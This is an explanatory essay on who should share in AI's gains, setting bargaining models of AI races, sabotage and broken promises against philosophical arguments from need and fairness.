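# Who Should Share in AI's Gains: Those Able to Threaten or Those in Need

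## What AI benefit sharing is and why people propose it

AI benefit sharing is any deliberate effort to give other people or countries access to the gains from artificial intelligence (AI). They may receive the resources for building AI, the use of finished models, or money.

Suppose that the country with the most advanced AI receives two requests for a share of the benefits. One comes from a rival state with large AI data centres, the other from a poor state with none. The rival offers to slow its own AI programme in return, with the obvious threat that it will speed up if refused. The poor state has no programme to slow, and asks because its people lack medicine and schooling that AI, or the money it earns, could help to provide. A government might well agree to both requests, but for different reasons. If the budget ran short, whom it cut would depend on which reason it thought mattered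 more.

Both states have counterparts in current diplomacy. The United States restricts China's access to high-end computer chips but licenses some sales, including of Nvidia's H200 processors, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Poorer countries made their case at the United Nations in September 2026, where 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from five in 2022. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council that developing countries could not remain "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

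### Three things to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as any effort to support or speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. This definition allows for any motive, so it includes both a gift to the hungry and a payment to placate a rival. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains under conditions of safety. A payment that a rival obtained by threats would be unlikely to count under that definition. The broader definition is more useful for comparing reasons to share, because it does not assume that only fair transfers count as sharing.

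Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that a giver can share.

**Development resources** are the computing power ("compute"), skilled engineers, data, and knowledge of how to train a model that a country needs to build or adapt AI for itself. Several governments could jointly fund a pool of compute, as states do for particle physics at CERN, and grant time on it to developers in poorer countries. The compute alone would help little in countries with few engineers to use it.

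**Access to models** means letting people use systems that someone else has built, whether through an app, through an application programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests to the model, or by downloading the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. One way to widen access is regional pricing, which means charging less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, or $240 a year. That is at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, which is $1,145 a year or less. Netflix and Microsoft already vary their prices by country for profit, so this form of benefit sharing overlaps with ordinary business.

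**Financial proceeds** are the money that AI earns. Under one proposal, an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay out the dividends across borders. The fund's value would rise with that of the companies, so it would presumably be worth the most when AI was disrupting economies most.

What is shared largely determines who benefits. Cash can go straight to the neediest people in low-income countries. Compute goes first to AI developers, and other citizens benefit later from what the developers build. Access to a model is of little use to the third of the world's population without reliable internet. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, add that money gives recipients the most freedom but may not increase a country's role in AI development.

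### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Some transfers also change what the recipient can do to the giver. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) separates benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between the two roughly as it was, from power sharing, which shifts it. Monitored API access to an American model is benefit sharing, because the provider can watch what the user does and cut off access at any time. Handing over the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) is power sharing, and so is granting a veto over how the leading country develops or deploys its best systems.

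The line between benefit sharing and power sharing is fuzzy, as Justen says. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but it can buy chips, and a very large grant that the giver cannot revoke starts to look like power. The effect of a transfer also depends on who receives it. A shipment of chips that gives a poor country its first research centre could help a close competitor erase the giver's lead. Because there is no natural threshold, it seems best to treat power sharing as one end of a scale.

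The distinction still matters because the two states in the opening example probably need different offers. A state that gives up its own advanced AI programme takes a large risk, since the leader might later break its promises and leave it with little in return. Justen concludes that power sharing may be necessary to win such a concession. A country asking for medicine and schooling may not need a share of power, although the Congolese minister wanted influence over the rules as well as material benefits. Giving technology to a competitor can also be dangerous. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which the gift narrows the gap, raises the weaker side's chance of winning a race, and so tempts it to enter one it would otherwise have avoided.

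### The motives people give

Dennis and colleagues sort the reasons for benefit sharing into three groups.

*Inclusive growth* is the aim of getting AI's economic and social gains to people who would otherwise receive them late or not at all. Most of these people live in low- and middle-income countries. When the GovAI report appeared, only 17% of the targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals were on course worldwide for 2030, and the shortfall affects these countries most. The aim also covers workers in any country whose jobs AI takes over.

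*Technological self-determination* is a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside control. A country could grow richer by using foreign AI and still lack this capacity.

*Geopolitical aims* are those of the leading AI states themselves. By sharing AI's benefits, these states might persuade other countries to accept safety standards, reduce the incentive to race by making it less damaging to lose, strengthen defences against shared dangers such as cyberattacks and epidemics, or win allies and customers.

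Dennis and colleagues describe growth and self-determination as altruistic motives, and they acknowledge that geopolitical aims can conflict with both. Their clearest case is coercion. A country that comes to rely on foreign AI for its public services can be pressured, because the supplier can threaten to withdraw the AI. Anyone who cares about self-determination would consider this a serious harm, but a supplier with certain geopolitical aims may welcome it. A leading state could even create a need for sharing by restricting technology that the market would otherwise have spread, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. More generally, states will be most reluctant to share AI when it matters most to their security, which may also be when others have most to gain from it.

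The motives do not always conflict. Dennis and colleagues recommend that leading states fund internet and other digital infrastructure in poorer countries now, because it would help people there and open markets for the leading states' own firms. It is unclear how often the motives align this well. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) think that equity "barely influences decision-making" and that competition between the United States and China determines most of what happens. This is the judgement of two specialists in an opinion article, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the export controls that both they and the GovAI report discuss.

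### Stability and fairness

These motives reflect two kinds of reason. The *stability rationale* is the view that gains should be shared to stop others from racing, sabotaging or rebelling. The *fairness rationale* is the view that gains should be shared because the recipients have a moral claim to them.

The stability rationale depends on *threat capacity*, an actor's ability to impose losses on others if it gets no acceptable share. For a state, this might mean the ability to build a dangerous system of its own or to wreck someone else's. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses a doctrine called MAIM, under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate AI, by covertly degrading its training runs or damaging its data centres. An actor can have threat capacity without making a threat, and a prudent government may offer it a share before it makes one.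 *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an early version of such a bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one risky technology. If the laggard lost its ability to pursue that technology, this reason for sharing with it would disappear.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues on moral grounds that everyone, rich or poor, is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing directly to making them. In practice, this fairness rationale usually puts the *worst off* first, meaning the people with the lowest living standards, because their needs are the most urgent. The usual measure is extreme poverty, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a figure of one person in ten living on the equivalent of less than $3 a day.

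The fairness rationale gives claims to people, while the stability rationale directs benefits to whoever can do the damage, which in world politics is usually a government. Many poor people may live under a rival government, and under the fairness rationale they have the same claim as anyone equally poor elsewhere. But a payment to their rulers can keep the peace even if none of the money reaches them.

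The motives in the GovAI report do not divide neatly between the two rationales, as the following comparison shows.

| Aim discussed by Dennis and colleagues | Likely recipients | Rationale behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in low- and middle-income countries | Poor countries and their residents | Fairness |
| Help for workers whom AI displaces | Workers in rich and poor countries | Fairness, and stability where unrest is likely |
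| Technological self-determination | Countries with little AI industry | Fairness, as a claim to independence rather than to relief from need |
| Wider acceptance of safety standards | States that might stay outside an agreement | Stability |
| Less racing | States able to pursue advanced AI | Stability |
| Collective security | Countries exposed to shared dangers | Mainly mutual protection against third parties |
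| Strategic partnerships | Allies and growing markets | Mainly the giver's own advantage |

The last two rows matter because not every strategic gift is meant to keep the peace. A leading state might subsidise AI exports to win customers from a competitor, even if those customers threaten no one. Dennis and colleagues do describe one strategic case that belongs under stability. If the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might share some benefits with competing states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe.

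The stability rationale also applies within a country. Dennis and colleagues warn that mass automation could cause political polarisation and a backlash against AI, which gives a government a reason to compensate displaced workers even if it cares little about their welfare. The same reasoning applies to wealthy elites who could finance a revolt and soldiers who could carry one out, though neither group is likely to be poor. Workers may become needier while losing some of their ability to threaten, since the automation that takes their wages also weakens strikes. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect governments to do more about inequality at home than abroad because the incentives at home are stronger.

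A single policy can rest on both rationales. Payments to displaced workers relieve hardship and may also prevent riots, and a minister can stress whichever reason suits the audience, so it is hard to tell from speeches which one shaped the scheme. A better test is to ask who would lose payments if only one rationale counted. Suppose a fund pays both of the states in the opening example. If only stability counted, the poor state would lose its share, assuming it could do no serious damage when refused. If only fairness to the worst off counted, the rival government would lose the payment it received for its restraint, although its poorest residents would keep their claim to help. The same test works within a country. A government that cared only about order would keep paying unemployed workers who could protest in the capital, but could ignore those in remote villages. One that cared only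 about need would keep paying the villagers, and might stop paying a laid-off software engineer with ample savings.

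## Sharing for stability: what actors who could disrupt must be offered

A government that shares AI's gains only to keep the peace will want to know the smallest share that achieves this. Conflict wastes value, because races, sabotage and revolts use up resources and destroy things the two sides could have divided. An actor disrupts when it expects to do better by disrupting than by accepting the share on offer, so the offer must be worth at least as much to it as disruption. An actor's *outside option* is what it can expect without an agreement, and its *participation minimum* is the smallest share that makes agreement at least as good.

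A government can also prevent disruption by making it less attractive. It could guard its data centres better or restrict a rival's supply of chips, which would lower the minimum it must offer. Most real policies probably combine such measures with sharing.

### The bargaining range

The usual model comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the puzzle that governments fight even though fighting harms both sides. If they could agree beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce, both would avoid that harm.

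In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a divisible good worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. When neither side minds risk, A expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from war and B expects 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives A more than p − c<sub>A</sub> and less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, the total cost they avoid by not fighting.

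The same reasoning can apply to an AI race instead of a war. Suppose the gains from advanced AI are worth 100, the winner of a race would take them all, and racing would reduce each side's payoff by 10. A rival with a 30% chance of winning expects 30 − 10 = 20 from racing, so 20 is its participation minimum. The leader expects 70 − 10 = 60, so it can concede up to 40 before it would rather race. The table repeats this calculation for other chances of winning.

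| Rival's chance of winning | What the rival expects from racing | Rival's participation minimum | Most the leader would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 30% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 60 |

A state with no chance of winning would lose 10 by racing, and one with a 10% chance would only break even, so nobody needs to pay either to stay out. Need does not enter the calculation, and it may even reduce what a state gets. Fearon points out that the bargaining range widens when the parties dislike risk. A poor state that could not withstand losing what little it has would presumably dislike risk more than a rich one and settle for less.

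The share that an actor already holds also matters. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than accept the existing division. A rival with a 30% chance of winning that already gets 25 of the 100 from its own AI industry is satisfied, so the leader doesn't need to offer it more. If it gets only 5, it needs another 15. In Powell's model, the probability of war is zero when the division of benefits roughly matches the division of power, and it generally rises as the gap between them grows. A scheme that aimed only at stability would therefore give most to actors whose power exceeded their share.

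Powell finds that bargaining never ends in war when each side knows the other's costs. The satisfied state offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and fighting, which in the example above is 20. Bargaining can fail when the costs are private. Suppose the leader does not know whether racing would cost its rival 5 or 15, so the rival's minimum could be either 25 or 15. The rival would accept 25 in either case, leaving the leader with 75. An offer of 15 leaves the leader with 85 if the rival accepts, but only 60 if the rival has the lower cost and races. The low offer is better for the leader on average if it thinks the chance that the rival has the lower cost is below 40%. At 30%, the low offer is worth an average of 77.5, so a leader interested only in its own expected gain would accept a 30% risk of a race.

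The leader cannot rely on the rival to say what it would accept, because a rival that would settle for 15 gains by claiming that it needs 25. Fearon considers private information, combined with reasons to lie about it, one of the two convincing explanations of why rational states fight. His other explanation, the difficulty of making promises that hold, may be a bigger problem for AI.

### Racers

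In a race, each side also has to worry about what the other will do if it holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this worry as people who favour racing see it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans across all cognitive tasks.) Two states get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, though the numbers only rank the outcomes. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A payment that a rival keeps whether or not it races would not solve it. Either the payment has to depend on restraint, or a share of the gains has to make losing the race less bad.

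*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. The model includes enmity, which is how much a team minds if another team wins. Teams with more enmity skimp more on safety to get ahead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for two states, each deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A pause lasts long enough to make development as safe as possible, and one state still reaches superintelligence first afterwards. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be greater than 1.

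The formulas of Roussel and colleagues show how much W matters. Take two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is feasible (an uncertainty of 0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, its chance rises to about 82%. When the winner takes everything, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival only if C is at least 1.59, meaning a catastrophe would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, so that W is 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.81. If both governments think a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as a win would be good, they will race when the winner takes everything, but neither gains by breaking a mutual pause when the loser keeps 30%.

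But the mutual race also remains stable. Even with W at 0.7, a state that expects its rival to race will race too, unless C is at least about 5.9. Sharing makes the pause possible, but the two governments still need to trust each other enough to choose it.

The weaker state is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose that the leader would win three times out of four if both paused, and that the winner takes everything. The leader's threshold for joining a mutual pause is then only about 0.3, but the laggard's is 2.9, because pausing leaves it likely to lose and get nothing. Giving the loser 30% lowers the laggard's threshold to 1.7. This is consistent with the bargaining model, in which weaker rivals have lower minimums. With a 25% chance of winning and racing costs of 10, the laggard would have a minimum of only 15 out of 100, but a request to pause, on its own, offers it nothing in return.

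These results warrant caution. Roussel and colleagues model a single decision by two states and take the 15% risk from surveys of experts, and their work has not yet been peer reviewed. They also define W to include hostility and how quickly winning brings a military advantage, and paying the loser would change neither. Money can therefore reduce W only as much as the loser cares about money, which may not be much in a contest between great powers.

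The form of the payment also matters, because a gift of technology can tempt a weaker competitor to race, as in the models that Dennis and colleagues cite. In the bargaining example, a shipment of chips that raises a state's chance of winning from 10% to 30% also raises its participation minimum from zero to 20. The leader must then pay a state that it could previously have safely ignored. Powell's results do not cover such cases, since he assumes that the terms of an agreement leave the balance of power unchanged. Cash and monitored access to models are safer in this respect than chips or model weights.

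It is also possible to pay for restraint that would have happened anyway. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American concessions for not racing would buy little today. They might still be worthwhile if they prevented a later race, but the case for them would then depend on a forecast of Chinese policy. (Whether such payments would encourage states to start programmes in order to be paid for stopping them is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

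### Saboteurs

A state that cannot win an AI race may still be able to disrupt it. Such a state wants to avoid being dominated by the winner, so offering it a share of the winner's profits may not address its concern.

Suppose that a rival's superintelligence would certainly lead to domination, a loss of 30 for this state, and that sabotage would mean a loss of 5. Assume also, for simplicity, that the sabotage is sure to work. The state then ends up at −30 if it does nothing and at −5 if it attacks, so only a deal that leaves it at −5 or better will stop it from attacking.

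A payment of 25 would do this in theory. But the payment is worth 25 only if the state can keep it, and a country that can dominate another can also take its money back. A guarantee reduces the chance of domination. If it cut that chance from a certainty to one in six, the expected loss would be 5 and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile. A weaker guarantee that halved the chance would leave the state with an expected loss of 15, so it would also need 10 in assets that it could protect.

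A state can be offered less if sabotage is unreliable. If an attack would fail half the time, the state expects to lose 20 by attacking, which is the 5 it loses by mounting the attack plus half of the 30. A deal that left it at −20 would then be enough. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states will attack each other's AI programmes. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving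 itself.

This suggests that what a leader must offer to keep the peace could change quickly. A state that sees a 10% chance of being dominated has an expected loss of 3, so it has no reason to attempt sabotage, which would set it back 5, and it needs no deal. Once the chance passes one in six, its expected loss exceeds 5 and it does need one. A leader that waited for credible threats before offering anything might have very little time to negotiate.

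In *Part III* of a series on security features for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss what guarantees might look like. They propose chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how someone was using the chip or block certain uses. They distinguish two kinds of assurance these chips might support.

A *balance-of-power guarantee* stops any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computing power used for training, share access to the leading models, or give each other a veto over new training runs. Under the simplest veto, each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI hardware. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use this power often. It is meant to give the lagging side leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share.

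A *sovereignty guarantee* lets the leader get ahead but bars it from using its lead to threaten other states' security. For example, the leader might promise not to build missile defences that would make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. Such a promise would be hard to verify in the long run, because the dangerous technology might be something nobody has thought of yet. Inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system.

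Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which would let them keep most of the benefits of their lead. Lagging states may prefer to push early for a balance-of-power guarantee, while they still have military and economic leverage. A share in decisions or in control over hardware may thus be worth more to a potential saboteur than a large transfer of money, but it also requires the leader to share power, which is a much larger concession. Aarne and Petrie describe both kinds of guarantee as radical and speculative.

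### Rebels

Rebels live under the government that makes the offer, and different groups want different things. Displaced workers may want an income and some security, soldiers may want pay and rank, and rich families may want the government to leave their property alone. A government that offered them all the same cash payment would probably overpay some and fail to satisfy others.

Suppose control of the country's AI wealth is worth 100. An army faction that has a 60% chance of seizing it, and would lose 10 in the attempt, expects to gain 50, so it must be offered at least 50 not to revolt. A scattered movement of unemployed workers that has a 20% chance, and would lose 30 through arrests and deaths, expects to lose 10 overall, so it need not be offered anything. The workers may be far more numerous and far poorer than the soldiers, but on these figures a government that cared only about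 stability would pay the soldiers.

Even a 20% chance may overstate what the workers can do. Fearon treats each side as a single decision-maker, but the members of a mass movement decide separately. Each worker takes a personal risk by joining a revolt, but would share in many of its gains even if they stayed at home. Unless someone organises them, the workers may pose a much weaker threat than their numbers suggest. The government might then find it cheaper to win over the organisers than to help everyone else.

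In a rival state, too, the people who decide may not be the ones who suffer. Fearon sets aside cases in which rulers enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thinks these cases are very important in practice. Take the rival with a 30% chance of winning the 100. If its ruler would enjoy the whole prize but bear only 2 of the 10 that racing costs, the ruler's minimum is 28 instead of 20. The leader has to meet that minimum, regardless of what would be good for the rival's country.

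### Actors whom a share may not satisfy

The argument so far assumes that everyone dislikes conflict, roughly agrees on who would win, and cares about something that can be divided. Fearon defends versions of all three for wars between states, but they may be less likely to hold for AI.

Some actors value the contest itself. Fearon notes that war would not be wasteful to states that enjoyed fighting for its own sake, and a government could similarly value an advanced AI programme as a matter of national pride. Suppose that racing gives the rival with a 30% chance an extra 15 in prestige, whether it wins or loses. Its participation minimum rises from 20 to 35, still below the leader's limit of 40. If the prestige is worth 25, the minimum is 45 and no deal is possible. In general, the bargaining range disappears once the total value that the two sides place on racing for its own sake exceeds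 the 20 that they would save by not racing. Pride therefore raises the minimum an actor will accept, and rules out a deal only if it is strong enough. The same is true of an ideological group that sees resistance as a duty, although no offer can satisfy a group that puts no limit on the value of its cause.

Status is a further difficulty, because only one country can be first. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible. States can pay each other, link one issue to another, or take turns, and he mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate building contracts. But he accepts that politics can rule out a compromise that is possible in principle. In the quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, nobody seems to have suggested that the two candidates alternate as king. States could share the credit for superintelligence by building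 it together. Aarne and Petrie list a joint international project among their balance-of-power options, but they call it a significant political ask. Leaders who had told their voters that the race was about national greatness might find such a project especially hard to accept.

The leader can be ideological too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the most common fear behind American calls to race is that an authoritarian state would use AI to dominate the world and entrench totalitarian rule. A government that believes this will value winning very highly and will hesitate to fund or equip the state it fears, even when, under the bargaining model, a payment would leave it better off than a race.

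The assumption that both sides roughly agree on who would win may be the weakest one in the case of AI. In one of Fearon's examples, two sides dispute $100, and each can fight for it at a cost of $20. If each is certain it would win, each demands at least $80, and no division satisfies both. Smaller disagreements can also prevent a deal. Suppose the prize in an AI race is worth 100 and racing would cost each side 10. If the rival puts its own chance of winning at 50% and the leader puts the rival's chance at 20%, the rival will want at least 40, but the leader will concede no more than 30. With these costs, no deal is possible if the rival's estimate of its own chance is more than 20 percentage points above the leader's estimate of that chance.

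Disagreements of that size seem quite likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise and often wrong. A state may also not know that hackers have already compromised its systems. Better measurement and inspection could therefore make a given share more likely to prevent disruption. They would also carry some risk, since Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that competitors who know a lot about each other's progress may take fewer safety precautions.

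### Promises that a dominant leader could break

Actors promised a share of future AI wealth may no longer be able to enforce that promise when the share is due. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to conflict but cannot reach it because one of them would later have reason to break it.

The rival in the earlier example has a participation minimum of 20. Suppose the leader offers it 30 of the 100, payable once advanced AI exists, if it gives up its own programme now. By the time the payment falls due, the rival's chance of winning a renewed contest may have dropped to 5%. Its minimum would then be zero, and a leader acting only on the stability rationale would have no further reason to pay. The rival can foresee this when it receives the offer.

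The more the rival doubts the leader's word, the more the leader must promise. The rival discounts a promise by the chance that the leader will pay, so a promise of 30 meets the rival's minimum of 20 only if the rival thinks that chance is at least two-thirds. If the rival puts the chance at 50%, the leader must promise 40, the most it could concede and still prefer a deal to a race. Below 50%, no promise that an honest leader would want to make is large enough. A dishonest leader would willingly promise more, so a larger promise might only make the rival more suspicious.

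The same problem arises within a country. Suppose that workers who can still shut down the economy have a 40% chance of winning a revolt for control of its AI wealth, at a cost of 10, so they would accept no less than 30. After automation makes strikes useless, their chance falls to 10% and their minimum to zero. A promise of permanent income may not calm them now, because they know that the government will later be able to cut it safely. They would have reason to ask instead for something harder to take away, such as shares in AI companies or seats on the bodies that control the money.

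In the worst case, a rival that cannot trust the leader's promises may attack before the balance of power shifts. Fearon argues that preventive war between rational states results from this commitment problem, not from the shift itself. A rising state could in principle pay a declining one to accept the change if the declining state could rely on the payments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the same reasoning to AI and consider preventive war particularly plausible if a state that might gain dominance will not, or cannot, credibly commit in advance not to use it.

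The leader can make its promise more credible by paying before it becomes dominant, or by giving the other side some power that it will keep after that. If the leader pays 20 today, the recipient doesn't have to trust it to pay later, but the recipient is protected only if a dominant leader could not seize the money. The leader also has to trust the recipient not to take the money and race anyway. Smaller payments in return for steps that both sides can check would limit what each could lose at any one time, though the last steps would remain the most dangerous.

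Aarne and Petrie propose hardware mechanisms meant to give the weaker state lasting power. They describe a way to share a model on another state's secure chips so that the provider could not later withdraw it, and the recipient could use it in private but not copy it. A mutual veto over hardware would also let the weaker state keep some leverage. Both proposals have limits. A copy of today's best model may be worth little against a leader with a much better one, and a switch that disables the leader's chips works only as long as the leader depends on those chips. The weaker state could also use the veto to extract concessions from the leader, so the leader would need assurances in return.

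The severity of the commitment problem depends mainly on how dominant a winner could become. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first to AGI would let a state dominate the others completely. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself has since argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, while other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, the losers of a race could still retaliate against a winner that stopped paying, and ordinary treaties backed by that possibility might be enough. But if the winner could disarm everyone else, no promise of later payment would be reliable, however large, and a rational rival would insist on receiving power while it could still refuse the deal.

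## Sharing for fairness: need and other moral claims

A dominant leader that shared AI's gains only for stability could stop sharing with anyone who had lost the power to disrupt. Moral claims do not depend on that power. If a sick child has a claim to medicine that AI helped to discover, she has it however weak her government is. But philosophers disagree about what gives people such claims, and their answers affect who would receive a share and how much.

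### Five arguments that everyone has a claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for their view that everyone has a claim to benefit, but consider none decisive alone. A theoretical chance to benefit would not satisfy this claim. For example, a free medical chatbot is no use to someone without electricity.

The most urgent claims come from human rights. People have rights to basic goods such as food, health care and education. When a technology is the only way, or the best feasible way, to secure these goods, those who control it may have a duty to share it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already includes a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". They accept that AI is not yet necessary for most of these goods, but it could become so if, for example, AI diagnosis were the only realistic way to give a rural district competent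 medical care. On one common view, the duty would fall first on the district's government and, if that government failed, pass to whoever was best able to help, which might be the AI's developer.

This argument supports only a limited claim, as its proponents admit. Once the people in the district have adequate care, food and schooling, it gives them no claim to more, however rich the developer becomes. That threshold can rise over time, since what counts as a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology available at the time.

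The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no upper limit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use it without paying royalties. It has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. A strict consequentialist, who thinks that everyone must always bring about the best available outcome, would condemn the Chamberlens. The argument from beneficence needs only the weaker premise that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it.

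A developer could reply that advanced AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should judge the cost relative to the good it does, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too. The timing of the cost also seems to matter. Letting one more clinic use an existing model is fairly cheap, but a requirement to give away all future profits might stop anyone from building the model. Doing the most good also may not mean benefiting everyone. If a fund could save more lives by spending all its money in ten countries, strict consequentialists would have no reason to hold back a share for people elsewhere.

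The third argument is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. Many people think it is unfair for anyone to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. If the fortunate have a responsibility to reduce this unfairness, sharing technology is one way to do it, because access to technology greatly affects a country's prospects. The argument would apply even in a world without poverty, as long as some people were born with better prospects than others. It also does not depend on what caused global inequality.

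Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the step from unfairness to responsibility is controversial. Someone can agree that the child has had terrible luck and still deny that strangers who did not cause it owe her anything. It is also unclear why the fortunate should share technology instead of sending money. Part of the answer is that technology shapes people's later opportunities, and the rest is that money is not being transferred on the necessary scale.

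AI developers also depend on other people's work. They use logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago, research that taxpayers paid for, and a vast public store of data. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that those who draw on humanity's shared stock of knowledge should put something back. They add that a fair return should go to the people who sustain technological progress today, including teachers, miners of rare earth minerals and workers who keep transport systems running.

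The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people do not have to pay for public goods they receive without seeking them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers exploit public knowledge on an industrial scale rather than receiving it passively. They also note that Nozick was discussing debts that others may collect by force. Even if he was right, then, a developer might have a duty to give something back, although his argument would still count against a compulsory tax. A harder problem is that young children and the inhabitants of remote islands may have contributed nothing. The proposed solution is that benefiting everyone is the best practical policy, since nobody can trace every contribution. This seems reasonable for a modest universal payment but less convincing for a large one, because even rough evidence would show that some people contributed far more than others.

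The last argument is about the world economy. Many philosophers think that principles of justice apply to institutions people must live under, because those institutions must be justifiable to them. The rules of world trade and finance affect almost everyone, states enforce them with sanctions, and most people never chose them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider these rules unjust, partly because they often shelter industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poorer ones, and because they let whoever rules a country sell off its natural resources. AI developers benefit from this system and may be able to offset some of its effects, so they share the responsibility for doing so.

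This argument gives the strongest claims to people whom the system harms, but it depends on a disputed account of why they are poor. The philosopher John Rawls thought a country's prosperity depended mainly on its own political culture and institutions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013). If he was right, the rules of trade explain less of the poverty that AI's gains are supposed to remedy.

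Together, the five arguments make a good case that everyone should get something. They do not settle how much each person should get, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some people may have larger claims than others. A fund with limited money would need a way to rank those claims.

### Sufficiency, priority and equality

People who want AI's gains to favour the poor might have any of three principles in mind. *Sufficiency* means bringing everyone up to a threshold. According to *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), the modern literature on sufficiency seems to start with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who proposed it as an alternative to economic equality. *Priority* means that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. *Equality* means reducing the gaps between people.

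Suppose a government must choose one of three policies for sharing AI's gains. The policies would leave two citizens, Amina and Ben, with the incomes below. Anyone with an income of at least 10 has enough for a decent life.

| Policy | Amina's income | Ben's income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| B | 16 | 36 | 20 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Both citizens have enough under A and B, so someone who cared only about sufficiency would reject C but be indifferent between the other two. Someone who cared only about equality would choose C, even though it leaves both citizens poorer than A or B would. Most egalitarians would reject C because they also care about how well people live. A supporter of priority would choose B, which is best for both citizens, and would not consider its larger gap bad in itself.

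Priority also lets us weigh one person's gain against another's. For example, suppose the value of an income is its square root. Raising Amina's income from 9 to 16 then adds 1 unit of value, since the square root goes from 3 to 4. Raising Ben's from 36 to 49 also adds 1, but it takes 13 units of income instead of 7. A fund that followed this rule would usually help Amina first. It would help Ben instead if the money that could raise her income by 7 could raise his by more than 13.

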